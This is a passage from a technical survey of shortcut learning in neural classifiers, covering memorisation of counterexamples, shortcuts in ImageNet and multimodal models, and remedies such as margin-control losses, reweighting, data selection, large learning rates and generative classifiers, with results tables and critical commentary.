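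You et al. repeated the intervention on CelebA, where the smallest group is much larger. Switching off one channel changed training accuracy by 10.2 points for blond men and by at most 4.9 points for the other groups. A handful of pictures is therefore unlikely to explain the sensitivity of counterexamples. Since the measurement covers only training accuracy, it doesn't show that the channel stores details of particular faces.

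They also tried to counteract the supposed memorisation. At the start of each further pass through the data, they copied the network without the 0.01% of neurons with the largest weights. They then trained the full network to produce features similar to the copy's for the same picture, while continuing to train it on the labels. Worst-group accuracy rose from 64.0% to 80.9% on Waterbirds and from 47.0% to 55.6% on CelebA. These gains are weak evidence about the neurons, because the procedure also introduced a new training objective and a different loss for the labels. With cross-entropy in place of squared error, the Waterbirds figure was only 71.3%, and with ten further passes instead of twenty it fell to 55.0%, below the starting point.

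Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, found that methods that improve worst-group accuracy don't reduce memorisation, which they should if memorisation made the shortcut decide the answer. They measured memorisation with a *membership inference attack*, a method for inferring whether a network trained on a particular picture. The attacker trains many similar networks, some with the picture and some without it, and checks which group classifies the picture with confidence closer to the target network's. The attack works best on pictures that a network classifies much more confidently after training on them.

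On Waterbirds, when the attack wrongly flagged 3% of the pictures outside the training set, it identified 30.9% of the training pictures in the most vulnerable counterexample group. In the least vulnerable majority group it identified 3.1%, barely better than guessing. The figure for the counterexamples was 31.1% with group DRO and 33.2% with last-layer retraining. On CelebA, at a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 4.6% of the most vulnerable group after both standard training and group DRO, and 4.8% after last-layer retraining. Neither method lowered these rates, although both had narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy on the worst group.

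On Waterbirds, a more direct memorisation score was almost the same after standard training and after last-layer retraining, but it was higher for counterexamples after group DRO. Zhang, Pang and Mauw also compared the features that networks learned with and without group DRO. The two sets of features were about as similar as those from two runs of the same method, which agrees with Izmailov and colleagues' finding that group DRO mainly changes the last layer.

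The attack is an indirect measure, and the attacker's networks all used standard training, so it may work less well on networks trained in other ways. This mismatch would more likely make the attack miss memorisation than falsely detect it. A network can therefore keep its memorised counterexamples and still become much better at classifying new ones.

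## Shortcuts found in real datasets and released classifiers

Researchers planted most of the shortcuts described so far, so they knew *q* exactly. ImageNet has one label per picture and no record of backgrounds or textures, so researchers have to discover a shortcut before they can estimate *q* by counting. Many of these shortcuts are missing from most pictures. For those, the useful number is the share of counterexamples among the pictures that contain the shortcut, because the other pictures can't show whether it is reliable.

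### Textures in ImageNet models

Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, looked for textures that released ImageNet classifiers associate with particular objects. They used 362,880 synthetic pictures of 56 kinds of texture, such as braided, striped and fluffy, from a collection that Hoak and McDaniel (2024) introduced in *On Synthetic Texture Datasets*. They gave these pictures to a ResNet-50 and recorded which of the 1,000 ImageNet labels it returned. The association between a texture *t* and an object *o* is

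P(*o* | *t*) × (1 − *H*ₜ) × P(*t* | *o*) × (1 − *H*ₒ).

P(*o* | *t*) is the share of the texture's pictures that the network labels as the object, and P(*t* | *o*) is the share of pictures with that label that show the texture. The entropies *H*ₜ and *H*ₒ are large when a texture's pictures are spread over many objects, or an object's pictures over many textures, so the formula gives higher scores to exclusive pairs. The strongest pairs included braided textures with knots and waffled textures with waffle irons.

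The network classified more than 25,000 of the texture pictures, about 7% of the collection, as objects with over 96% confidence. This shows that a texture can be enough for a confident answer, but not that the texture is a shortcut. Hoak and colleagues point out that a waffled surface distinguishes a waffle from a pancake, whereas a paisley pattern doesn't make something an apron.

One study compared a network's output for each real photograph with the network's typical output for each texture, and assigned the photograph the texture that matched most closely. It then identified the most common texture in each class. Accuracy was up to 66 percentage points higher on photographs with their class's most common texture than on other photographs of the same classes.

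This gap is partly circular, because the network's own output determines which texture each photograph is assigned. If the network mistakes a wig for a knot for any reason, its output will resemble its output for braided textures, and the method will tend to label the photograph as braided. Errors therefore tend to create mismatched textures. Ten graduate students checked the assigned textures by choosing among four options for each photograph, and they agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This shows that the assigned textures contain some real information, but it doesn't remove the circularity.

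The same problem affects the result for ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 unaltered photographs that ImageNet classifiers confidently get wrong. More than 90% of the photographs had a texture other than the usual one for their true class, and in up to 60% the texture matched the usual one for the network's wrong answer. But such networks misclassify these photographs, so their outputs would rarely resemble those for the true class, whatever caused the errors. Having people label the textures would be a much better test.

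Hoak and colleagues found similar results in seven other networks, the most recent being ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022. They left larger vision transformers for future work. The figures may not hold for those models, which Burgert and colleagues describe as less biased towards texture.

### Photographs that contain only the shortcut

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, avoided much of this circularity by having people check what the pictures showed. For each class, they multiplied each feature by its last-layer weight, giving products that add up to the class's logit. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these products vary most across the class's training pictures. This splits the logit into a constant and one contribution per direction. In the hummingbird class, one direction corresponded to bird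 feeders, so its contribution estimates how much a feeder adds to the hummingbird logit.

To see what a direction responded to, they changed the pixels of a plain grey picture to make the direction's contribution as large as possible. In an ordinary network this produces meaningless noise, so they used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input. For each class, a researcher examined ten directions by looking at the generated picture, the five training pictures with the largest contributions, and heat maps of the regions responsible. They counted a direction as a shortcut if it consistently responded to something other than the class object. The work took about 13 hours. A second person checked the results, which left 322 shortcuts in 233 classes.

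In ImageNet's hummingbird class, a feeder is visible in 15% of the training pictures (just under 200), and part of one is visible in another 15%. No other class's training pictures show a hummingbird feeder, so the estimated share of counterexamples among pictures with a feeder is zero, and nothing in the training data pushes the feeder's weight down. Most hummingbird pictures have no feeder, so the network also had to learn to recognize the bird, but it still used the feeder as evidence. It even classified photographs of bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although "bee" is one of ImageNet's labels.

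Other shortcuts do have counterexamples. Water jets appear in pictures of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, and the networks classified many fountains with water jets as fireboats. Ordinary test accuracy can reveal that error because fountains are in the test set, but not that a network classifies graffiti as a freight car if no test picture shows graffiti without a freight car.

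Neuhaus and colleagues then built a test set called Spurious ImageNet. They searched the 9 million photographs of OpenImages for those in which a shortcut's direction contributed most to the logit. For each of 100 shortcuts, they kept 75 photographs that two people agreed showed the shortcut but not the class object. They also required at least two of four reference classifiers to predict the class, so a raw error rate on these photographs would be inflated.

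A small additional test gives a fairer idea of how often the error occurs, because its photographs were selected without using any network. The team collected ten photographs each of feeders without hummingbirds, canals or buildings without gondolas, and American flags without flagpoles. The ResNet-50 they had used to find the shortcuts predicted the missing object in 6, 8 and 7 of the ten, respectively. When they removed the positive contributions of the shortcut directions from the logits, the total fell from 21 errors to 7, so those contributions caused many of the errors. The test can't establish a general error rate, because it used only thirty photographs and one unusually vulnerable network.

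For the full test set, they measured each network's area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the network gives a class a higher probability for a randomly chosen real picture of that class than for a randomly chosen shortcut-only picture. A network that did not rely on the shortcuts should score close to 1. The table shows average scores for networks trained on ImageNet alone, on ImageNet-21k (a larger collection with many more labels), and on ImageNet-21k followed by ImageNet.

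| Network | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k only | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.943 | 0.910 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.929 | 0.893 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.931 | 0.917 |

ImageNet-21k has separate labels for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so it contains labelled counterexamples that ImageNet lacks. Both the higher scores and the drop after further training on ImageNet are consistent with these counterexamples weakening the shortcuts. However, ImageNet-21k also has far more pictures of everything else. ConvNeXt-L's gain may be exaggerated because a smaller ConvNeXt helped to select the test photographs, but ViT-B also improved and was not used in the selection. The drop did not occur in every network, since two with a different design, Swin, scored about 0.07 higher after the further training on ImageNet.

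A classifier can also score high while making many errors. One ConvNeXt-L scored 0.93 for "quill", where the shortcut is handwriting, but still classified more than 70% of the handwriting photographs as quills. Its confidence was usually somewhat lower for these photographs than for real quills, which is enough for a high score.

### Models that answer questions about pictures

Outsiders usually can't inspect the training pictures of multimodal language models, which give written answers to questions about images, so they can't estimate *q*. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) tested five such models using only their answers. For each object, GPT-4 suggested things that often appear with it, and a separate object detector ranked photographs by how clearly they showed each of those things. The team then asked the models whether the object was present.

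GPT-4o-mini recognised objects in 88.0% of photographs that showed the most influential accompanying cue and in 67.6% of photographs without it. When the object was absent, the model wrongly reported it 26 times as often with the cue as without it. Another benchmark, *MM-SpuBench* (2024), found that open and closed models rely on such cues to varying degrees.

The team chose the cue with the largest gap for each object, which exaggerates the gap, although a comparison with random rankings suggested that chance alone did not produce it. A more basic problem is that the photographs also differ in other ways. A fire hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller or more oddly lit than one in a street. The false reports are better evidence because those photographs contain no hydrant, so poor visibility can't explain the errors. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and the open models have at most 11 billion parameters,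 so these figures are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

### Cues in text, and what happens when they are removed

In text, a program can check every training example for a cue, and an editor can remove the cue without changing the meaning much. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) did both in *UNMASK*. They showed GPT-4o training examples without their labels and asked it for superficial patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. They kept the patterns whose association with a label also held in a separate part of the data. Ten cues remained for MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs in which word overlap is a shortcut.

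They then trained BERT and RoBERTa in the standard way and tested them on each cue's counterexamples in the training data. A model that relies on a cue should wrongly return the label associated with that cue more often on these pairs than on pairs without the cue. Both models did so for all ten cues. The models had trained on these pairs and could have memorised some of them, which would make the effect harder to detect. The test still can't rule out that pairs with a cue are difficult for some other reason.

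For that, Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o rewrite pairs to remove a cue without changing the correct label. The program confirmed that the cue was gone, and a second language model checked the label. A cue passed if removing it lowered the average probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. The share of counterexamples in the table is calculated from the precision they report for each cue.

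| Cue | Label it predicts | Counterexamples among pairs with the cue | Average change in probability (points) | Models in which it passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 61% | −15.0 | Both |
| More than half the words shared | Entailment | 46% | −13.2 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 40% | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 47% | −7.9 | Both |
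| "And" or "but" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | Contradiction | 38% | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Is" or "there" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 28% | −6.8 | BERT |
| "All" or "always" in the first, "no" or "never" in the second | Contradiction | 17% | −7.4 | Neither |

These shares are far higher than the *q* of 0.2% given earlier for MNLI. That figure includes only pairs in which the first sentence contains every word of the second, as a share of all pairs in the dataset. An estimate of *q* therefore depends heavily on how broadly the shortcut is defined.

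Sharing more than two words has the largest effect of any cue and also the most counterexamples. It is barely informative, since a useless cue would have 67% counterexamples with three equally common labels. But reducing the overlap to two words usually means rewriting a whole sentence, while removing a negation may change only a few words. When a pair contained more than one cue, the edits also removed several at once. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat each change as an upper limit on what a single cue contributes. The last row's effect is about as large as some that passed, but it is uncertain because it rests on only 27 pairs, and the 17% appears to come from about six.

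A person checked 50 of the MNLI edits and found that five had shifted the correct label, for example by softening "never" to "rarely". If a tenth of all the edits did this and a model responded correctly every time, that alone could lower the average probability by up to 10 points. The actual drop from these shifts is probably smaller because they were subtle, but the smaller effects in the table still warrant some caution.

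The effects were larger on CivilComments, which has about 269,000 online comments for training, labelled as toxic or not. With standard training, BERT was 92.6% accurate on average, but only 59.0% accurate on the worst combination of toxicity and demographic group. All ten cues passed in both models, and removing them lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 24 to 67 percentage points. Seven of the cues concern identity or social issues, such as religion, race and sexual orientation. But the largest effect came from words such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic.

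Ravuru and Srivastava could test 13 cues in film reviews, words such as "terrible" and "superb", and none passed. Removing them changed the predicted probability by less than one point on average. They expected this because such words express the opinion that the label records. But BERT may still use those words. The edit has to keep a negative review negative, so other negative wording remains and can support the same prediction.

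### Shortcut, faint core feature or wrong label

Ice hockey pucks in ImageNet, like the insults in CivilComments, show how hard it is to classify a cue from a model's behaviour alone. Neuhaus and colleagues found that networks classified photographs of hockey players without a puck as "puck", which looks like an ordinary shortcut. But in many ImageNet pictures the puck is tiny, and in some it isn't visible. If the puck is too small to detect, the core feature is noisy, and even the best classifier for the training data would use the players. If the puck is missing, the label is wrong for what the picture shows, and a network that learns to associate players with "puck" is fitting the labels.

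In all of these cases, the network makes the same error on the same photograph. Neither low accuracy on unusual pictures nor a large contribution to the logit can distinguish them. *Mask of Truth* notes that label errors and shortcuts both occur in medical datasets, where either can distort an evaluation. Telling the cases apart requires either reliable labels and information about how visible the core feature is, or the ability to change the training data and retrain.

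### When the scanner predicts the diagnosis

Some of the best-known natural cases come from hospital data. Neuhaus and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector that did poorly at other hospitals because it had learned to recognise where an X-ray came from. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* similarly describes how COVID-19 X-ray classifiers could rely on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. If most of the sick patients in a training set come from one hospital, counterexamples are scarce, and the hospital becomes a shortcut for the diagnosis.

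*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* examines the same mechanism with scanners instead of hospitals. Photoacoustic imaging sends pulses of light into tissue and records the resulting ultrasound, and each device leaves recognisable traces in its images. The researchers trained classifiers to detect peripheral artery disease while varying the correlation between device and diagnosis, measured by a coefficient that runs from −1 to 1. They trained one classifier at −0.5, which corresponds to a *q* of 25% if both devices and both diagnoses were equally common, so counterexamples were not rare.

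This classifier performed well only when the test data had the same correlation or a stronger one in the same direction. Its AUC for detecting the disease fell sharply as the correlation in the test data moved away from that in training. The AUC of a classifier trained without the correlation remained stable on every test set. The device correlation is therefore a much more likely cause of the drop than label errors, which would have affected both classifiers. The comparison doesn't rule out a faint core feature, because the scans may often leave the diagnosis uncertain.

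## Interventions as tests of the explanations

The scanner experiment shows that a correlation in the training data matters, but it does not explain why a few counterexamples fail to correct the classifier. To test an explanation, researchers can leave the correlation in the data and change one suspected cause, such as the loss, the weight on each example or the size of the training steps. If the explanation is right, the classifier should rely less on the shortcut. Even then, the result can be ambiguous, because one change often affects several suspected causes.

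### Making the margins equal

A classifier that relies on a shortcut has larger margins on majority examples than on counterexamples. In the four-point dataset these margins are *u* + *s* and *u* − *s*, so they can be equal only if *s* is zero. Cross-entropy doesn't push towards equality, because it rewards a larger margin on any example. Puli and colleagues therefore designed *margin-control* losses, which fall until an example's margin *m* reaches a target and then rise again. They tested four:

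- *Spectral decoupling*, which Pezeshki and colleagues had introduced in *Gradient Starvation*, adds λ*m*² to cross-entropy. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.18.
- *Marg-log* adds λ ln(1 + *m*²), a gentler penalty on very large margins.
- *σ-stitch* is ordinary cross-entropy up to the target and its mirror image beyond it.
- *σ-damp* replaces *m* in cross-entropy with *m*/(1 + e^(*m*/*T*)), which peaks when *m* is about 1.28*T*.

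The theorem behind these losses uses the same model as the max-margin proof, in which each of *n* examples has one core feature, one shortcut feature and *d* − 2 noise features. If *d* is less than *n* and a linear classifier gives every training example the same margin, then with probability 1 the classifier uses only the core feature. Each example supplies one equation for the *d* weights. Using only the core feature satisfies every equation, and with more equations than weights there is no other solution. This reasoning requires at least one counterexample, and one is enough however small *q* is. With none, the shortcut is a rescaled copy of the core feature, so a classifier can use either one and still give every example the same margin.

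When *d* exceeds *n*, as it does in most deep networks, many classifiers give every example the same margin. Some are close to the memorising classifier from the max-margin proof, which uses the shortcut and the noise to give every example a margin of about 1. A classifier with equal margins may therefore still combine the shortcut with memorisation.

The margins can also take a long time to become equal. In the four-point model, once the margins are near the target, the majority margin closes its remaining gap at a rate proportional to 1 − *q* and the counterexample margin at a rate proportional to *q*, so at *q* = 1% the counterexample margin is 99 times slower. Under cross-entropy the shortcut settles at a fixed size, whereas here it shrinks to zero, but a large network can memorise the counterexamples before the shortcut disappears.

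In the simulation with 1,000 examples and *d* = 300, σ-damp raised accuracy on the reversed test set from less than 40% under standard training to nearly 100%. The theorem covers that case but not the small neural network that had also failed under standard training. Margin control still raised that network's accuracy to 100%. The results on real data were more modest.

| Loss | CelebA, worst group | Waterbirds, worst group | CivilComments, worst group |
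|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Marg-log | 82.8% | 78.2% | 68.4% |
| σ-damp | 79.4% | 78.6% | 69.6% |
| σ-stitch | 81.1% | 75.9% | 67.8% |

Each figure is the average of only two runs. The margin-control losses don't use the shortcut in training, but Puli and colleagues tuned all the methods on validation data with group labels. They also gave these losses separate settings for each label, because the labels are unbalanced, so some of the gain may come from treating the rarer label differently.

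The results support the idea that unrestricted margins help a shortcut persist, but they don't isolate the max-margin bias as the cause. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed spectral decoupling as a remedy for gradient starvation, and in a deep network it could work by reducing that starvation. Puli and colleagues object that spectral decoupling also works in the linear simulation, which violates an assumption of the starvation theory.

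Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that a shortcut can dominate even when the loss controls the margins. They analysed linear networks on data that form clusters, such as landbirds on land and landbirds on water. Suppose the cluster centres all have size 1 and lie at right angles to each other. After training with squared error, the weight in the direction of a cluster that makes up a share *π* of the data is

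*π*/(*v* + *π*),

where *v* is the average variance within the clusters. If *q* is 5% and each kind of bird is equally common, the two majority clusters have shares of 47.5% and the two counterexample clusters 2.5%. With *v* = 0.1, the weights are 0.83 and 0.20. With no variance, they are all 1.

Squared error is lowest when every example has a margin of exactly 1, so pressure toward larger margins can't explain this imbalance. But the clusters spread in every direction, which makes the core feature noisy, and Ye and colleagues showed that the best linear classifier should then use the shortcut. The result is therefore consistent with the equal-margin theorem, and it suggests that margin control will help less on tasks where the core feature varies a lot between examples.

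### Giving early mistakes more weight

If counterexamples have too little influence because majority examples outnumber them, giving them more weight should help, but someone first has to find them. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use a network's early mistakes as a guide. They train a network in the standard way for a limited number of passes and collect the training examples it misclassifies. They then train a second network on all the data, with each collected example repeated many times.

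The method assumes that the first network learns the shortcut before the core feature, and that training stops before the network memorises the counterexamples. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when the first network trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data, and worse when it trained for much less or much more. LaBonte and Muthukumar describe assumptions of this kind as tenuous, although the network in their own XOR model learns the shortcut first.

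*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) proves a condition under which early errors do separate counterexamples from majority examples. In a very wide network, it is enough that (1 − 2*q*) times the strength of the shortcut exceeds the strength of the core feature. Early in training, the expected margin is then positive on majority examples and negative on counterexamples. A small *q* makes the condition easier to meet, but if the core feature is stronger than the shortcut, the early errors need not be counterexamples.

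| Dataset | Standard training, worst group | Just Train Twice, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MNLI, with negation as the shortcut | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

Unlike Group DRO, Just Train Twice doesn't need group labels for the training data. Average accuracy with Just Train Twice was 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points lower than with standard training.

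The gains are large, but the early errors match the counterexamples poorly. The first network misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of its errors. Each group's share of the errors is its share of the training data multiplied by how over-represented Liu and colleagues found it among the errors.

| Waterbirds group | Share of training pictures | Share of early errors |
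|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 53% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 27% |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 19% |
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 1% |

More than half of the early errors are majority examples of the rarer label. On CelebA, by the same calculation, about three quarters are blond women and only 9% are blond men. Just Train Twice therefore makes the label frequencies more equal as well as giving counterexamples more weight. This side effect matters, since worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7% when Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the repeated set.

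Replacing every collected picture with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy only to 86.0%, which suggests that the mix of groups matters more than the particular pictures. The test provides little evidence about waterbirds on land, though, because the original set already contained about 49 of the 56 such pictures, and a random replacement would be nearly identical.

These results seem to conflict with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who found that extra weight stops working in a network large enough to fit all its training data. The results differ because of how long the network trains and how strongly large weights are penalized. Liu and colleagues chose these settings for the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they chose them for average accuracy instead, training was typically longer and the penalties weaker, and most of the benefit disappeared, as the max-margin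 theory predicts.

### Training on a selected tenth of the data

Unlike extra weight, discarding majority examples can change what training converges to. Fazla and Hashemi developed a way to do this without group labels, using a proxy for memorisation. An example's memorisation score is how much less likely a network is to classify it correctly when trained without it. Calculating this directly requires training many networks. Earlier work showed that an example's total loss over training bounds the score, so Fazla and Hashemi used the average loss instead.

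One experiment used two networks and measured each example's loss in both. After each pass, the first network's low-loss examples were given more weight, which strengthened its reliance on the shortcut. That network was then frozen, and the logarithms of its probabilities were added to the second network's logits during training. The second network could lower the loss only by learning what the first had missed, mainly the core feature. An example is likely a counterexample if its loss is high in the first network, and its core feature is hard to learn if its loss is high in the second.

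The selection starts with the likely counterexamples and fills any remaining places with likely majority examples. These cover the whole range of core difficulty in a small selection, but are the examples with the easiest core features in a large one. A new network then trains on the selection in the standard way, except that both labels have equal weight, as in every column below.

| Dataset | All the data, worst group | Random tenth, worst group | Selected tenth, worst group |
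|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 62.2% | 91.9% |
| Coloured digits, *q* = 0.5% | 56.6% | 1.8% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 66.0% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars | 66.0% | 51.1% | 84.3% |

Training on a random tenth of the data gave worse results than training on the full dataset every time, so the gain comes from which examples remain. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%, but on coloured digits it rose from 76.0% to 91.8%.

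Keeping only the hardest examples doesn't work as well. Training on a tenth of Waterbirds, selected using a common difficulty score called EL2N that measures the size of a network's errors, gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.1%. On UrbanCars, the same method gave 28.5%, well below the accuracy from a random tenth. Fazla and Hashemi attribute such failures to scores that mix the difficulty of the shortcut with that of the core feature.

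They also argue that the most harmful training examples are majority examples with an easy shortcut and a hard core feature, and cite a finding that a few of these can be enough to make a network rely on the shortcut. Under the geometric skew theory, this happens because classifying those examples without the shortcut takes large weights. The comparison above doesn't isolate this effect, because the selection changes both the share of counterexamples and the difficulty of the remaining examples. For example, a tenth of Waterbirds is about 480 pictures, so keeping all 240 counterexamples would raise *q* from 5% to 50%.

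### Taking larger training steps

The theory of training over time suggests a different kind of remedy, which is to raise the *learning rate*, the setting that controls the size of each training step. In the four-point model, reliance on the shortcut settles where the pulls from majority examples and counterexamples cancel. With small steps the classifier approaches this point gradually, but larger steps can carry it past the point.

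Suppose a classifier has learned only the shortcut and *q* is 2.5%. Its margin is then *m* on majority examples and −*m* on counterexamples.

| *m* | Counterexamples' share of the total loss | Counterexamples' share of the pull on the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 16% |
| 3.66 | 79% | 50% |
| 5 | 95% | 79% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 98.7% |

Past a logit of 3.66, the counterexamples contribute more to the update than all the other examples combined, even though they are only one example in forty. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto et al., 2025) proposes a similar mechanism for deep networks, in which a large learning rate makes the logits grow quickly while the network still follows the shortcut. The network becomes confidently wrong on counterexamples, and their loss produces large updates that disrupt its reliance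 on the shortcut. With a small learning rate, this effect is weaker, and the network can keep the shortcut while memorising the counterexamples.

In networks trained at a range of learning rates, accuracy generally rose with the rate until training became unstable. Except for CelebA, accuracy was measured on test sets in which the shortcut is uncorrelated with the label.

| Core feature and shortcut | *q* | Network | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
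|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, colour | 2.5% | Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| | | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| | | ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Left digit, brighter right digit | 2.5% | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Object, corruption | 10% | ResNet-18 | 35.2% | 47.8% |
| Object, accompanying digit | 10% | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Blond hair, gender (CelebA) | 0.9% | Swin transformer | 40.9% (worst group) | 48.2% (worst group) |

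The method needs no information about the shortcut, except perhaps to choose the learning rate. Its effect on a large network can be enormous, but the gain on CelebA was only about 7 points. Some of the earlier comparisons between large and small networks may therefore partly reflect the researchers' choice of learning rate.

Two results support the proposed mechanism. Across learning rates, test accuracy rose with the peak share of a batch's loss that came from counterexamples during training. On CIFAR-10 photographs, Barsbey and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 after the first 1,000 steps and kept almost all the benefit of the higher rate, so the important changes happen early. The first result is only a correlation, and Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have a complete explanation.

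Other settings can have similar effects. With a ResNet-18 on coloured digits, accuracy ranged from 72.3% to 92.2% across learning rates, from 68.4% to 90.3% across batch sizes, and from 71.7% to 89.7% across settings of a penalty on squared weights. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared optimisers on the staircase task of Qiu and colleagues. Adam gave higher test accuracy than plain stochastic gradient descent, and networks trained with Adam represented the core feature more strongly and the shortcut more weakly.

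Puli and colleagues instead think that large learning rates help because, combined with a strong weight penalty, they keep the margins from growing, much as a margin-control loss does. Their best CelebA network had a loss of about 0.4 on both majority examples and counterexamples. But on two digit datasets, Barsbey and colleagues found that the average losses of the two groups were closer together at low learning rates than at high ones. Puli and colleagues measured their network at its best point, after 13 passes, whereas Barsbey and colleagues generally trained until the network fitted every example, so both descriptions could be right for different stages of training.

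The direction of the results fits the batch-size theory of Li, Gai and Zhang, since larger steps and smaller batches both make training noisier. The results don't confirm that theory's mechanism, because Barsbey and colleagues propose a different one, which depends on how cross-entropy treats confident mistakes and could operate without randomness. Barsbey and colleagues also cite earlier work in which networks learned to give less weight to misleading features under both full-batch and mini-batch training, but not in the limit of infinitely small steps. This suggests that step size is itself a cause. Full-batch training at several learning rates, on data with a known shortcut, would separate the two explanations more clearly.

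### Modelling the whole picture

All the remedies so far keep the task of predicting a label from an input, in which an easy shortcut can cause gradient starvation. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested whether the task itself is the problem.

A *generative classifier* learns how likely each input is, given a label. To decide whether a picture shows a cow or a camel, it compares how likely the whole picture is under each label, then uses Bayes' rule to account for how common each label is. For images, Li, Kumar and Pathak used a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove random noise from pictures. They added noise to the test picture and chose the label that let the model remove it most accurately. For text, they used a language model that predicts each word from the label and the preceding words, and chose the label that made the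 text most probable.

A generative classifier keeps learning from images of cows on grass after it has learned the grass, because it also has to predict the cow's legs, head and markings, and it can nearly always predict them a little better. On CivilComments, the gradients from majority examples quickly shrank in an ordinary classifier. In the generative classifier, they stayed about as large as those from counterexamples and grew slightly during training.

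The table compares methods trained and tuned without group labels. All the networks started from random weights. Camelyon consists of tissue slides from several hospitals, one of which is reserved for testing. FMoW consists of satellite images from different regions and years.

| Dataset | Standard, average | Standard, hardest test | Generative, average | Generative, hardest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
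| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The "hardest test" is the worst group, except for Camelyon, where it is the new hospital. For FMoW, the worst group is the worst region in later years.

Generative classifiers did better on the hardest test for each dataset, but their average accuracy was lower by 1.2 points on CelebA and 10.8 points on CivilComments. On CelebA, an ordinary network trained with equal numbers of each label reached 68.9% worst-group accuracy, nearly matching the generative classifier, and had a higher average. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers followed the same relationship between average and worst-group accuracy as ordinary networks, so they may simply have learned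 better features overall.

A test on CivilComments shows that modelling the whole input isn't enough. Li, Kumar and Pathak trained a language model to predict a comment's words first and its label last. Like the generative classifier, this model had to learn about every part of the comment, but its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% for an ordinary classifier of the same design and 61.4% for the generative one. A continuing learning signal therefore doesn't help much if the model still learns to map features to the label in the ordinary way. This fits the finding that networks often represent the core feature well but give it too little weight.

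Linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier, sets those weights by modeling the inputs for each label as a cloud of points, with the same shape for both labels. Li, Kumar and Pathak applied it to data with *q* = 10%, a core feature equal to the label plus noise, and a shortcut of size *B*. With plentiful data, the shortcut adds 4.4 to the margin of a majority example and subtracts 4.4 from that of a counterexample. *B* cancels out, so making the shortcut larger doesn't increase its influence. The core feature adds 2/σ² to the margin on average, where σ is the standard deviation of its noise.

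At σ = 0.15, the core feature contributes 89, and the shortcut is negligible. At σ = 0.6, the core feature contributes 5.6, and the classifier gets about 37% of new counterexamples wrong, whereas ordinary logistic regression with plentiful data would get about 16% wrong. In the simulations, discriminant analysis likewise did better than logistic regression when the core feature was cleaner and worse when it was noisier. Logistic regression also did better when the accidental details were weak, which leaves a classifier less to memorise.

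Generative classifiers are also limited by the computation they need. They have to evaluate the input once for every possible label, and the diffusion version repeats this with many samples of noise. Li, Kumar and Pathak say these classifiers currently need too much computation to be practical.

### Very few counterexamples, and how to choose the settings

Few of these experiments test very small values of *q*, and those on CelebA are harder to interpret because its labels are unbalanced. Fazla and Hashemi provide the widest comparison at *q* = 0.5%, using coloured digits.

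| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training with equal label weights | No | No | 56.6% |
| Group DRO | Yes | Yes | 58.7% |
| Just Train Twice | No | Yes | 74.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | No | Yes | 74.2% |
| Learning from Failure | No | Yes | 77.0% |
| Training with equal group weights | Yes | Yes | 81.5% |
| Selected tenth of the data | No | No | 83.4% |

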